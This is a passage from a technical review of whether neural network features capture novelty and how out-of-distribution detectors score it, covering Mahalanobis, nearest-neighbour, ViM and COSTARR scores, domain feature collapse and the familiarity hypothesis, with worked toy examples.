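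Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this departure to the captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 across 21 language models. It was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions, and still 0.59 when they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test.

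Herbst and colleagues found that vision and language models shared over 30% of their neighbours on detailed captions, compared with about 50% for models of the same kind. The figure is much higher than the original 16%, but they also used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so the objection about fine detail still applies. On Wikipedia data, about 100 high-variance directions preserved most of the agreement. Models could therefore agree by this measure while differing on properties that account for little variance.

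The shared structure still seems meaningful. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on distinctions in meaning that match human judgements.

### Good predictions without the underlying laws

If broad prediction led to general features, a network that predicts planetary orbits should be able to reuse those features for other questions about the same physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. The model predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions.

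Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

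Using force as the test may explain part of the failure. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its own mass, so a network barely needs that mass to predict positions, although the force depends on it. This could explain a failure to encode the planet's mass, but not a failure to encode its distance from the sun.

Vafa and colleagues' more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, measures how a network extrapolates from a few examples. For the board game Othello, they assigned random labels to board positions, fine-tuned the network on a small sample, and examined its predictions for other games. If the network organises games by the board they lead to, its predictions should match for two move sequences that produce the same board and often differ for sequences that produce different boards. They scored each of these properties from 0 (uninformative) to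 1 (perfect).

| Network | Training before the probe | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello transformer | none | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello transformer | next move | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, walk along a line | none | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Transformer, walk along a line | next step | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, walk along a line | none | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, walk along a line | next step | 0.78 | 0.92 |

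The next moves that the Othello networks rated most likely were legal about 90% of the time, but learning to predict moves did not make the transformer's extrapolations depend more on the board. On the other task, which had only five positions on a line, the LSTM (a recurrent network) did much better than the transformer, perhaps because it has to carry the position forward in its summary of earlier inputs.

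The errors reflected the training target. The networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. This fits the idea that training keeps the information needed to predict the target, although predicting well over a whole game would require more than knowing the current legal moves.

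Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, raise a different problem, that two networks can give identical outputs while one is organised much worse inside. They studied small networks that compute a colour for each position in a picture. One network, from an open-ended evolutionary search, drew a skull. They used ordinary gradient descent to train another to draw exactly the same picture.

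Because each neuron has a value at every position, Kumar and colleagues could display it as a picture and compare the evolved and trained networks in full. They describe the trained network as "fractured", because it handled parts of a single concept, such as symmetry, with separate mechanisms, and "entangled", because mechanisms that should be independent affected each other. Changing weights in the evolved network was more likely to vary the picture coherently than in the trained one. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, but present this as a hypothesis from a toy domain and do not claim that gradient descent always causes it. The trained network had only one picture to learn, so the experiment does not test whether a broader target would help.

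### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test new models on detailed captions to settle whether agreement between vision and language keeps growing, and can use such captions for millions of pictures to settle whether it extends to fine detail. Comparing trained and untrained models using Gröger and colleagues' correction would give a better estimate of how much similarity comes from training.

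Other disagreements depend on what "general" means. Huh and colleagues find that models share broad structure. Koepke and colleagues find this too, but would call it full convergence only if the details also matched. Shai and colleagues look for a hidden state that a regression can recover from the features. Vafa and colleagues require the network to rely on that state when it learns something new, and Kumar and colleagues ask whether one mechanism serves every use of a concept. A network can meet Shai and colleagues' standard and fail the other two, so the results on belief states and orbits are compatible.

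To detect new inputs, features must respond to differences that nobody listed in advance. A broader training target makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

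## How novelty is scored in feature space

A novelty score compares an input's features with stored features from familiar inputs. Most methods work with any trained network and follow the same steps:

1. Choose a layer, usually the last one before the head.
2. Run the network on a *reference set* of in-distribution inputs, usually its training data, and store their features.
3. Choose a distance, which measures how far a new input's features are from the stored ones.
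4. Compute this distance for held-out in-distribution inputs and set a threshold that accepts 95% of them.
5. Compute the distance for each new input and flag the inputs above the threshold.

Using the training inputs in step 4 could make the threshold too strict, because their features often lie closer to the class means than those of other familiar inputs. Setting the threshold requires no OOD inputs, which Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stress as an advantage in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. But setting it this way controls only how often the detector flags familiar inputs by mistake, not how many OOD inputs it catches.

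### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest choice is the Euclidean distance from an input's features to the average of the stored ones. This treats a movement of 0.5 the same way in every direction, even if the training inputs vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures each movement relative to the usual spread in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a score for network features in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute a mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix S for the spread of the features around their class means:

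MD_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The novelty score is the smallest of these values over all classes. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction of S, and aᵢ is the input's distance from the class mean along that direction, the formula becomes

MD_c(h) = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + ...

Each term is a squared number of standard deviations. Papers usually omit the final square root, since it doesn't affect the ranking.

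Suppose the toy encoder passes shape at a gain of 1 and colour at a gain of 0.1, and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each feature. For simplicity, we treat the training data as one group with its mean at (0, 0). The shape feature has a variance of 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 and a standard deviation of 1.02. The colour feature has a variance of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.224. An input with a colour value of 5 moves the colour feature by 0.5 on average. The table compares this input with one whose shape value is 2, ignoring the noise added to these two inputs.

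| Input | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance (with the root) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 2, colour 0 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| Shape 0, colour 5 | 0.50 | 2.24 |

By Euclidean distance, the first input is much more novel, although about one in 22 ordinary inputs has a shape value at least as extreme. The second input looks unremarkable by the same measure because about two thirds of ordinary inputs lie farther than 0.5 from the mean, but fewer than one in a million have a colour value as extreme.

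Mahalanobis distance ranks the two inputs correctly, but about 8% of ordinary inputs score higher than the second one, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs would also accept it. If each new input includes fresh noise, the Mahalanobis detector flags about half of the inputs with a colour value of 5, and the Euclidean detector flags about 6%.

The result depends on how strongly the encoder passes colour:

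| Gain for colour | Movement in feature space | Mahalanobis distance (with the root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mahalanobis distance corrects for the encoder's scaling but not for its noise. Without noise, the distance would be exactly 5 for any gain above zero. At a gain of zero, the features contain no information about the unusual colour, so no distance can detect it.

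### When whitening helps and when it hurts

Dividing by the training covariance is called *whitening*. It gives low-variance directions more weight, which helps if new inputs differ from familiar ones in those directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found a clear example in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. The nine directions with the most variance around the class means gave an AUROC of 0.881. The other 503 gave 0.941, slightly more than all 512 (0.939). Euclidean distance gave 0.893.

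Those other directions were nearly useless for the network's task. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted new classifiers to the features, the top nine principal components gave 94.1% accuracy and the rest gave 20.5%. Complete neural collapse in a ten-class network would also leave nine directions. The detector therefore worked mainly because training had not removed information that was hardly needed to predict the target.

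Whitening hurts when most low-variance directions contain nothing useful. Suppose we add 510 noise features to the toy encoder. After whitening, each feature adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so ordinary inputs score about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A colour value of 5 raises the average by about 5, which is now too little to notice.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets differed clearly along the 120 directions with the most variance, but the remaining directions contributed so much to the sum that the AUROC was only 0.750. Their fix, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without using the labels:

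RMD_c(h) = MD_c(h) − MD₀(h)

Directions unrelated to class have about the same mean and variance in both fits, so their contributions cancel. This raised the AUROC to 0.811.

The subtraction can also remove the evidence that an input is new. In the toy dataset, colour has the same variance within each class as overall, so a colour value of 5 adds 5 to both terms and leaves the difference unchanged. The relative distance is suited to detecting new classes that differ from the known ones in the same ways as the known ones differ from each other, but not to detecting changes in appearance unrelated to class. Even for new classes, its advantage can disappear. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance scored 0.944 and the relative one 0.931.

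Small variances are also hard to estimate accurately. If we estimate the variance of the colour feature as 0.025 instead of 0.05, its contribution to the score doubles. A common remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_α = (1 − α) S + α v I

Here v is the average variance over all directions. With α = 0 the score is the Mahalanobis distance, and with α = 1 it ranks inputs by Euclidean distance. In the toy example, α = 0.1 reduces the contribution of a colour value of 5 from 5 to about 2.5.

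Balachandran (2026) tested shrinkage in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, using measurements of how a network's features respond when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. Shrinkage improved the AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they moved the covariance towards the identity matrix, although the resulting Gaussians fit the training features less well. But in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) report that a vision transformer detected new inputs best using mainly its low-variance directions. The right amount of whitening depends on where the new inputs differ, which cannot be determined from the training data alone.

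### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance describes each class as an ellipsoidal cloud. Sun and colleagues tested the features of a CIFAR-10 network and found that the classes did not follow the Gaussian distribution this assumes. Their alternative is the distance to the k-th nearest stored example, after scaling every feature vector to length 1:

r_k(h) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = h/‖h‖

This distance is large wherever stored examples are sparse, whatever the shape of the cloud. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

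In the toy example without the scaling step, stored examples are about 12 times sparser around the input with a colour value of 5 than at the centre. With enough stored examples, that input's k-th nearest neighbour is 3.5 times as far away as the centre's, compared with 2.6 times for the input with a shape value of 2. The method therefore ranks the two inputs in the same order as Mahalanobis distance does, even though it measures Euclidean distances. With hundreds of features, however, no realistic reference set is dense enough for this argument to hold, and high-variance directions can dominate again.

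On five OOD datasets, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29.2% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. On house numbers, however, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9.2% and the nearest-neighbour score 28.0%.

### Confidence and residuals

Other scores use the head's confidence and flag an input as novel if its largest softmax probability is low. Li and colleagues point out that this measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, not distance from the features seen in training.

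Confidence and distance from the training data can give opposite results. Suppose the toy head becomes more confident in "round" as the first feature increases, and more confident in "square" as it decreases. An input with a shape value of 0 gets the lowest possible confidence, although it lies at the centre of the training data. An input with a shape value of 10 gets very high confidence, although it is 9.8 standard deviations from the centre. Colour has no effect because the head gives it no weight. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about real networks, whose class scores lose any part of the features to which the head's weights do not respond.

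They therefore add a measure of what lies outside the *main subspace*, which contains the directions in which the training features are largest. If P projects onto this subspace, the residual is

r = h − Ph

and its length ‖r‖ measures how much of the input's features these directions fail to reproduce. (ViM first shifts the origin so that the head has no constant term.) A later section describes a novelty score for chess concepts that also relies on how well a set of directions reproduces something.

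With shape as the only main direction in the toy example, a colour value of 5 leaves a residual of 0.5. This exceeds the 95% threshold of 0.44, so the detector flags the input that Mahalanobis distance accepted. It does so because ordinary variation in shape no longer adds to the score. But it would not flag a shape value of 10.

ViM combines the residual with the class scores lᵢ by turning it into the score of an extra class:

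ViM(h) = e^(α‖r‖) / (e^(α‖r‖) + Σ e^(lᵢ))

The constant α makes the average extra score on the training data equal to the average of the largest class score. The extra score gives the pet classifier the third share that it lacked. Suppose the largest class score averages 4 in training, and an airplane image scores 4 for cat and 0 for dog. If the image has an average residual, the third share is 49.5%, which is normal for a pet photograph with the same class scores. If its residual is twice the average, the third share is 98.2%.

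### What a score means

A high score means the input's features are unusual for the chosen encoder, layer, distance measure and reference set. Changing any of these can change the result.

Janiak and colleagues compared scores on twelve vision models fine-tuned or trained on ImageNet. The table shows FPR@95 in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Score | Average over models | Best model | Worst model |
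|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 52.7 | 44.8 | 58.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1 | 30.1 | 50.0 |
| ViM | 38.2 | 25.0 | 53.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 25.3 | 45.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 26.9 | 44.9 |

Among the scores that use feature geometry, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of score. A more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better encoder for OOD detection. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers on NINCO, a carefully checked set of OOD photographs. The model with 87.1% classification accuracy wrongly accepted 58.2% of the photographs, while the model with 84.5% accuracy wrongly accepted 31.3%.

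Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied much more in the first model than they would under a Gaussian. Inputs with short vectors got low novelty scores whether they were new or not. Even a plain black image can go undetected because it activates the network so weakly. Scaling all vectors to length 1 improved detection consistently across 44 models. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on this scaled version and also uses how much an input's distances to the class means vary.

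Novelty scores usually use features from the last layer before the head, but properties irrelevant to the prediction target tend to be hardest to decode there. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays of patients without medical devices. They then used Mahalanobis distance to detect X-rays of patients with pacemakers as out-of-distribution (OOD). The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer and 0.751 at the best layer. When they trained on men and treated women as OOD, a different layer was best. They could identify the best layers only by testing on the OOD images.

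Combining layers does not automatically solve this. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) shows that the best layer weights depend on the OOD data used to tune them. Instead of weighting layers, its method joins the features of several layers into one vector and multiplies the vector's Mahalanobis distance inside the main subspace by its squared residual outside it. With the same settings throughout, this gave the best average AUROC across natural, medical and industrial images. The product can miss an input that is unusual in only one respect, because a factor near zero cancels the other, but this is less likely when the subspace has many dimensions.

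Novelty scores also depend on what the reference set contains. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a few extreme training features can make nearby out-of-distribution inputs look familiar. Pulling these values towards the centre lowered the FPR@95 of nearest-neighbour scoring by 5.65 percentage points on photographs of plants.

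Balachandran changed only the reference set, in 20 comparisons using four networks. Each time, the network had already been trained on thousands of images of the classes that the detector was supposed to flag. With those classes in the reference set, the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78. Removing their features raised it to between 0.81 and 1.00, because classes the network had learned then counted as new.

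## Why new inputs can look familiar

If a new input's features match those of familiar inputs, no distance measure or reference set can reveal that it is new. This was largely true of the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, which used a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified about 95% of images from those three classes correctly. In a plot of the first two principal components of its features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.537. Such a plot can omit differences in other directions, but with complete neural collapse, the features of a three-class network would vary in only two directions.

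The head's confidence does not help in such cases, because the head receives only the features. Li and colleagues trained another small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

The same thing happens with text. BART, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences from fiction, conversations and other sources. Li and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, four confidence scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of the caption pairs, so they did not detect the change. But the labels mean the same thing in both datasets, so anyone who wants a detector to ignore covariate shifts would not count this as a failure.

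### What a labelled probe can find

A detector can miss a new input because the features do not capture what is new about it, or because they capture it but the score gives it too little weight. To tell these cases apart, Li and colleagues used an *oracle probe*, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and new inputs, which no real detector has. They fitted the probe to the features of four networks trained on ImageNet (two ResNets and two vision transformers), using three sets of new images: unseen classes from ImageNet-OOD, photographs of textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist.

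Li and colleagues treat the difference between the probe's AUROC and 1 as an error that no score on those features can remove. On the harder datasets, even the probe could not cleanly separate new images from familiar ones. They compared twelve models of different sizes and found that this error shrank only slowly as models grew. It was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained without labels on a huge image collection. The best of six standard novelty scores always did worse than the probe, partly because irrelevant directions add noise to the scores (next section).

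We can use the toy encoder to calculate how large the gap between a probe and a score can be. As before, the encoder multiplies colour by 0.1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the new inputs have a colour value of 5. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe trained on plenty of labelled examples and that of Mahalanobis distance after we add 510 features of pure noise.

| Gain for colour | Labelled probe | Mahalanobis distance |
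|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The information is present in the first row but barely affects the score, and it is absent in the second row. The scores alone, 0.54 and 0.50, are not enough to tell these cases apart.

The claim that no score can remove the probe's error is too strong, because the probe is linear. Suppose half of the new inputs have a colour value of 5 and the other half −5, with the familiar inputs in between. No linear probe can do better than chance, but a distance score could detect both halves. Some of the test images may also not be new. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 20% of the Textures dataset overlaps with ImageNet's classes.

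Garrepalli (2022) had already proposed this kind of probe in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, along with a second test that trains the encoder on both the known and the new classes. If even that encoder's features do not separate the known classes from the new ones, the problem is the architecture or the images, not what the original target left out. On standard image benchmarks, Garrepalli found that both the features and the scores needed improvement.

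### Why outliers and scale help only partly

A network might learn more of the missing features if its training data includes some outliers. In *outlier exposure*, the network learns to assign equal softmax probability to each known class for outliers.

When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, detection improved for most kinds of new images, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. The network's classification accuracy also fell by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as noisy or blurred images.

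Adding an "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The extra class gives the network a new target, so it learns what separates the known classes from those particular outliers.

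Training on more varied data helps for much the same reason. Some of the models Li and colleagues tested had first been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. These models were much better at detecting those images as new, although their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly differed, probably because they had already learned features for the supposedly new classes.

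### The domain feature collapse theorem

Many networks learn from only one kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that these networks can fail even on inputs that differ obviously from their training data. A tissue classifier, for example, has to tell one tissue from another but never has to recognise that an image shows tissue.

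Their theorem divides the input x into class features x_y and domain features x_d, and makes these assumptions:

- The two parts are independent, and the class features fully determine the label y.
- All training inputs come from one domain. The domain features may vary, but only within that domain.
- The network's features z depend only on the input and are sufficient for the label.
- Training finds the lowest possible information bottleneck loss, I(x;z) − β I(z;y).

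It follows that I(x_d;z) = 0, so the learned features z contain no information about the domain features x_d. The proof is similar to the earlier argument about minimal sufficient features. All sufficient features predict the label equally well, so the loss is lowest for those that take the fewest bits to store. Storing any information about x_d would take extra bits.

For example, Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels the purple cartoon character Barney as a dinosaur because it ignores his color.

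### Testing frozen and fine-tuned features

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on eleven datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and yoga poses. In each dataset, they held out a random third of the classes as new classes within the domain, and repeated this five times. The out-of-domain inputs included handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

They compared a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each dataset with a small DINOv2 model whose features they left unchanged. Their FPR@95 figures seem to reverse the definition used so far. The group's next paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and defines FPR@95 as the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. AUROC is the same under both definitions. The table averages over ten datasets and leaves out the eleventh, which contains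 photographs of rocks.

| Features and score | New classes: FPR@95 | New classes: AUROC | Out of domain: FPR@95 | Out of domain: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.651 | 0.9% | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, largest softmax share | 61.8% | 0.783 | 38.9% | 0.874 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 0.761 | 25.8% | 0.911 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 0.784 | 16.2% | 0.944 |
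| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 0.758 | 2.5% | 0.992 |
| Domain filter, then Mahalanobis | 60.0% | 0.786 | 11.8% | 0.963 |

The frozen features were excellent at detecting other domains but poor at detecting new classes within the domain. Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes but made detection of other domains much worse. The ResNet had started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining on varied images did not prevent this decline.

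The *domain filter* in the last two rows uses the two networks in turn. It first measures the distance in frozen DINOv2 features from an input to its 50th nearest training image, and rejects the input if this distance exceeds a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. It then computes an ordinary novelty score on the fine-tuned features for the inputs that pass. Averaging the two scores instead would let an unreliable score from one network obscure a reliable score from the other.

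When the second step used nearest neighbours, the filter removed most out-of-domain errors and hardly changed the results for new classes. It helped less when the second step used Mahalanobis distance. DINOv2 may have seen images like the test images during training, but Yang and colleagues consider this unlikely for chest X-rays, which the frozen features separated from colon tissue almost perfectly, with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

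The filter did badly on the rock photographs, with an FPR@95 of 52.5%, although frozen features alone reached 6.6%. The features contained the necessary information, but odd training images, such as a marble countertop in the marble class, had pushed the filter's threshold too high. Accepting 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered the FPR@95 to 27.9%.

### Is the collapse inevitable?

For the loss in the theorem, Yang and colleagues are right that the collapse is "inevitable" and comes from the optimisation process itself, not from the architecture or training settings. But ordinary training uses cross-entropy, which does not penalise information about the input. In Kleinman and colleagues' odd-or-even networks, whether the last layer lost extra information depended on two training settings, the learning rate and batch size.

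The theorem's mutual information is also defined over the training distribution, in which the domain never changes. If every training image were red, colour would have zero entropy, and I(colour;z) would be zero for *every* encoder, including one that copied colour exactly. To conclude that the network will fail to detect that a blue test image is new, we need a further reason to think that its features do not respond to blue.

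Suppose the colour value x2 is 0 in all of the toy encoder's training inputs. The first feature is a·x1 + b·x2, so b has no effect on any training prediction and its gradient is zero. If b starts at 0.3 and there is no weight decay, it stays at 0.3, and a colour value of 6 in a test input shifts the feature by 1.8. Training on varied colours would have driven b to zero. A single-domain dataset can therefore leave the network more sensitive to the domain than a varied dataset would.

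*Beyond the Class Subspace* shows that when a linear classifier trained with weight decay reaches the lowest loss, its features can be unaffected by any change perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes. For the general case, the paper claims only that cross-entropy does little to encourage a network to keep domain features and that regularisation discourages them.

Features can also retain information about an attribute that was constant during training. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, yet probes recovered race from the classifiers' features about as well as after training on a mixed dataset. Glocker and colleagues found a similar result for an X-ray network trained only on White patients, whose features predicted race better than those of an untrained network. Neither experiment tested whether a novelty score would flag faces or patients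 of another race.

The out-of-domain results themselves imply that much of the information survived. Fano's inequality links the error rate P of a detector to the information in its features. With equal numbers of familiar and out-of-domain inputs, it gives

I ≥ 1 − H_b(P)

where I is the information, in bits, about whether an input is out of domain, and H_b(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. For Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned ResNet, the threshold misses 5% of the out-of-domain inputs and flags 16.2% of the familiar ones, an error rate of 10.6%. The features must therefore contain at least 0.51 bits out of a possible 1. The same calculation for the largest softmax share gives only 0.24 bits, although both scores come from the same network.

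A poor score thus gives a low lower bound on the information, which could still be large. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their experiments do not directly measure I(x_d;z) or prove that it is zero. Fitting a labelled probe to the fine-tuned features would give a better estimate.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures where the information lies by dividing each feature vector into a part within the main class directions and a remainder. For six of eight datasets, the number of directions in which the features varied appreciably was close to the number of classes, as neural collapse predicts. Fine-tuning had weakened the signal that separates out-of-domain inputs from familiar ones, but in 28 of 30 training runs on these datasets, the remainder was still larger on average for the out-of-domain inputs.

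### Label blindness

Learning without labels avoids this collapse but can cause the opposite problem. If the toy encoder kept only colour, no score computed from its features could detect a new shape. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier paper by three of them, *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), which calls this *label blindness*. It occurs when what the network learns is independent of the labels that define the known classes.

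The earlier paper also introduced the test that uses held-out classes from the same dataset. According to Yang and colleagues, pretrained models used in a domain far from their training data fail this test, and so do methods that don't use labels. For instance, a method that detects anomalies by how badly it reconstructs them may reconstruct an unseen type of tissue as well as a familiar one.

They also attribute the frozen DINOv2 features' FPR@95 of 79.7% to a lack of class-specific information. The figure alone does not establish this, because it comes from an unlabelled score. Nearest-neighbour distance counts differences in lighting or texture as much as differences in class, so the classes might be separable along directions that contribute little to the distance. Showing label blindness would also require that a probe trained with labels fail to separate the classes.

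Labels do not solve the problem either. Even the best score in the table wrongly flagged about 60% of familiar inputs when set to catch 95% of inputs from new classes.

### Training a network to keep domain features

The domain filter needs two networks whenever it is in use. *Beyond the Class Subspace* instead proposes *teacher-guided training*, which passes some of the frozen network's information to the classifier during training:

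1. Compute the frozen DINOv2 features of every training image.
2. Remove the directions along which the class averages differ. What remains describes variation within classes, such as style and lighting.
3. Give the classifier a second head that predicts this remainder from its own features, and add the prediction error to the cross-entropy.
4. After training, discard DINOv2 and the second head.

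The method broadens the prediction target. If the toy network had a second head trained to predict colour, shrinking the weight for colour would increase the loss. The training images still come from one domain, so the method relies on variation within that domain to preserve features that also respond to other domains.

With a ResNet-50 and Mahalanobis distance, the average FPR@95 over eight datasets fell from 25.55% to 13.94% for out-of-domain inputs, and from 70.12% to 59.07% for new classes. Classification accuracy mostly stayed the same, but it fell by 4.1 percentage points for yoga poses. When the classifier was a fine-tuned DINOv2, the out-of-domain rate fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%, perhaps because the teacher's features added little. The frozen teacher alone reached 1.09%, so the classifier acquired only part of the teacher's sensitivity.

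### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed a more general explanation of missed novelty. Their *familiarity hypothesis* is that detectors respond to "the absence of familiar [deep] learned features rather than the presence of novelty" (quoted in Rabinowitz et al.).

Suppose the pet classifier's largest raw class score is the sum of its responses to ears, whiskers and fur. A typical cat scores 9, and the detector rejects anything below 6 as new. An airplane might score 2, and the detector would reject it because it has few of these features, not because it has wings. A cat standing next to an unfamiliar machine still scores 9, so the detector accepts the image despite the machine. A cat half hidden behind a sofa might score 5, and the detector would reject it although nothing in the picture is new.

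Dietterich and Guyer investigated the last kind of error. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) report in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that the pair found that covering part of an object can cause false alarms. We would expect this if the score measures missing familiar features. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) give further evidence in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*: inputs from new classes usually produce much weaker activations in the last layer than familiar ones do.

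The evidence on activation strength is mixed, however. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that some studies found smaller feature vectors for unknown classes and others found larger ones, with no consistent pattern. The hypothesis describes the largest class score well, but it fits Mahalanobis distance and the residual in ViM less well because they also rise when a feature is unusually strong, as with the extreme colour values in the toy encoder. These two scores can detect something new, provided that the features respond to it.

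### Scoring what the familiar features leave out

Rabinowitz and colleagues start from the same weakness that ViM addresses: class scores ignore features to which the head gives little weight. Their method, COSTARR, uses both the features F and the products H of each feature and the predicted class's weight for it. It joins them into one vector and compares this with the average vector of the predicted class:

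similarity = ½ (1 + cosine of the angle between the two vectors)

The final score is this similarity multiplied by the largest class score, which is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high final score means the input is familiar.

Suppose the toy head gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0. Inputs with features (2, 0) and (2, 6) then both get a class score of 2. If the average features of the class are (1, 0), the first input has a similarity of 1 and the second 0.71. The unusual colour lowers the second input's similarity because F contains colour, although H does not.

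One ImageNet class shows the same effect. Known images of the class had an average class score of 8.96, and the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.14. COSTARR's averages were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369. Rabinowitz and colleagues also measured the share of correct decisions across five networks, using a threshold chosen in advance on other images. A decision was correct if it gave the right label to an image from a known class or rejected an image from an unknown one. On the NINCO photographs, COSTARR scored 69.3% with a ResNet-50, compared with 67.5% for the next best method. With the transformer Hiera-H, it scored 78.8%, compared with 75.8%.

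The combination helps more with some networks than others. On a related measure that averages over thresholds, COSTARR scored 0.699 with the ResNet-50 on NINCO, compared with 0.681 for a version using only the similarity of the features and 0.365 for one using only the products. With Hiera-H, the corresponding scores were 0.812, 0.809 and 0.807. COSTARR also cannot recover colour if the encoder does not pass it on at all.

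Sivaprasad and Fritz try to overcome this last limitation by comparing the features with the input itself. They use a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given input amounts to a single set of weights on that input. These weights show which parts of the input produced the output. The novelty score is

1 − cosine of the angle between the weights and the input

so it is high when much of the input played no part in the result. They add this to an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance.

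A toy encoder that ignores colour has weights (1, 0). An input of (1, 0) gets a novelty score of 0, and an input of (1, 5) gets 0.80, even though both have the same features. An input with an ordinary colour value, (1, 1), gets 0.29. The method can therefore detect what the encoder leaves out, but it also counts harmless variation as novel.

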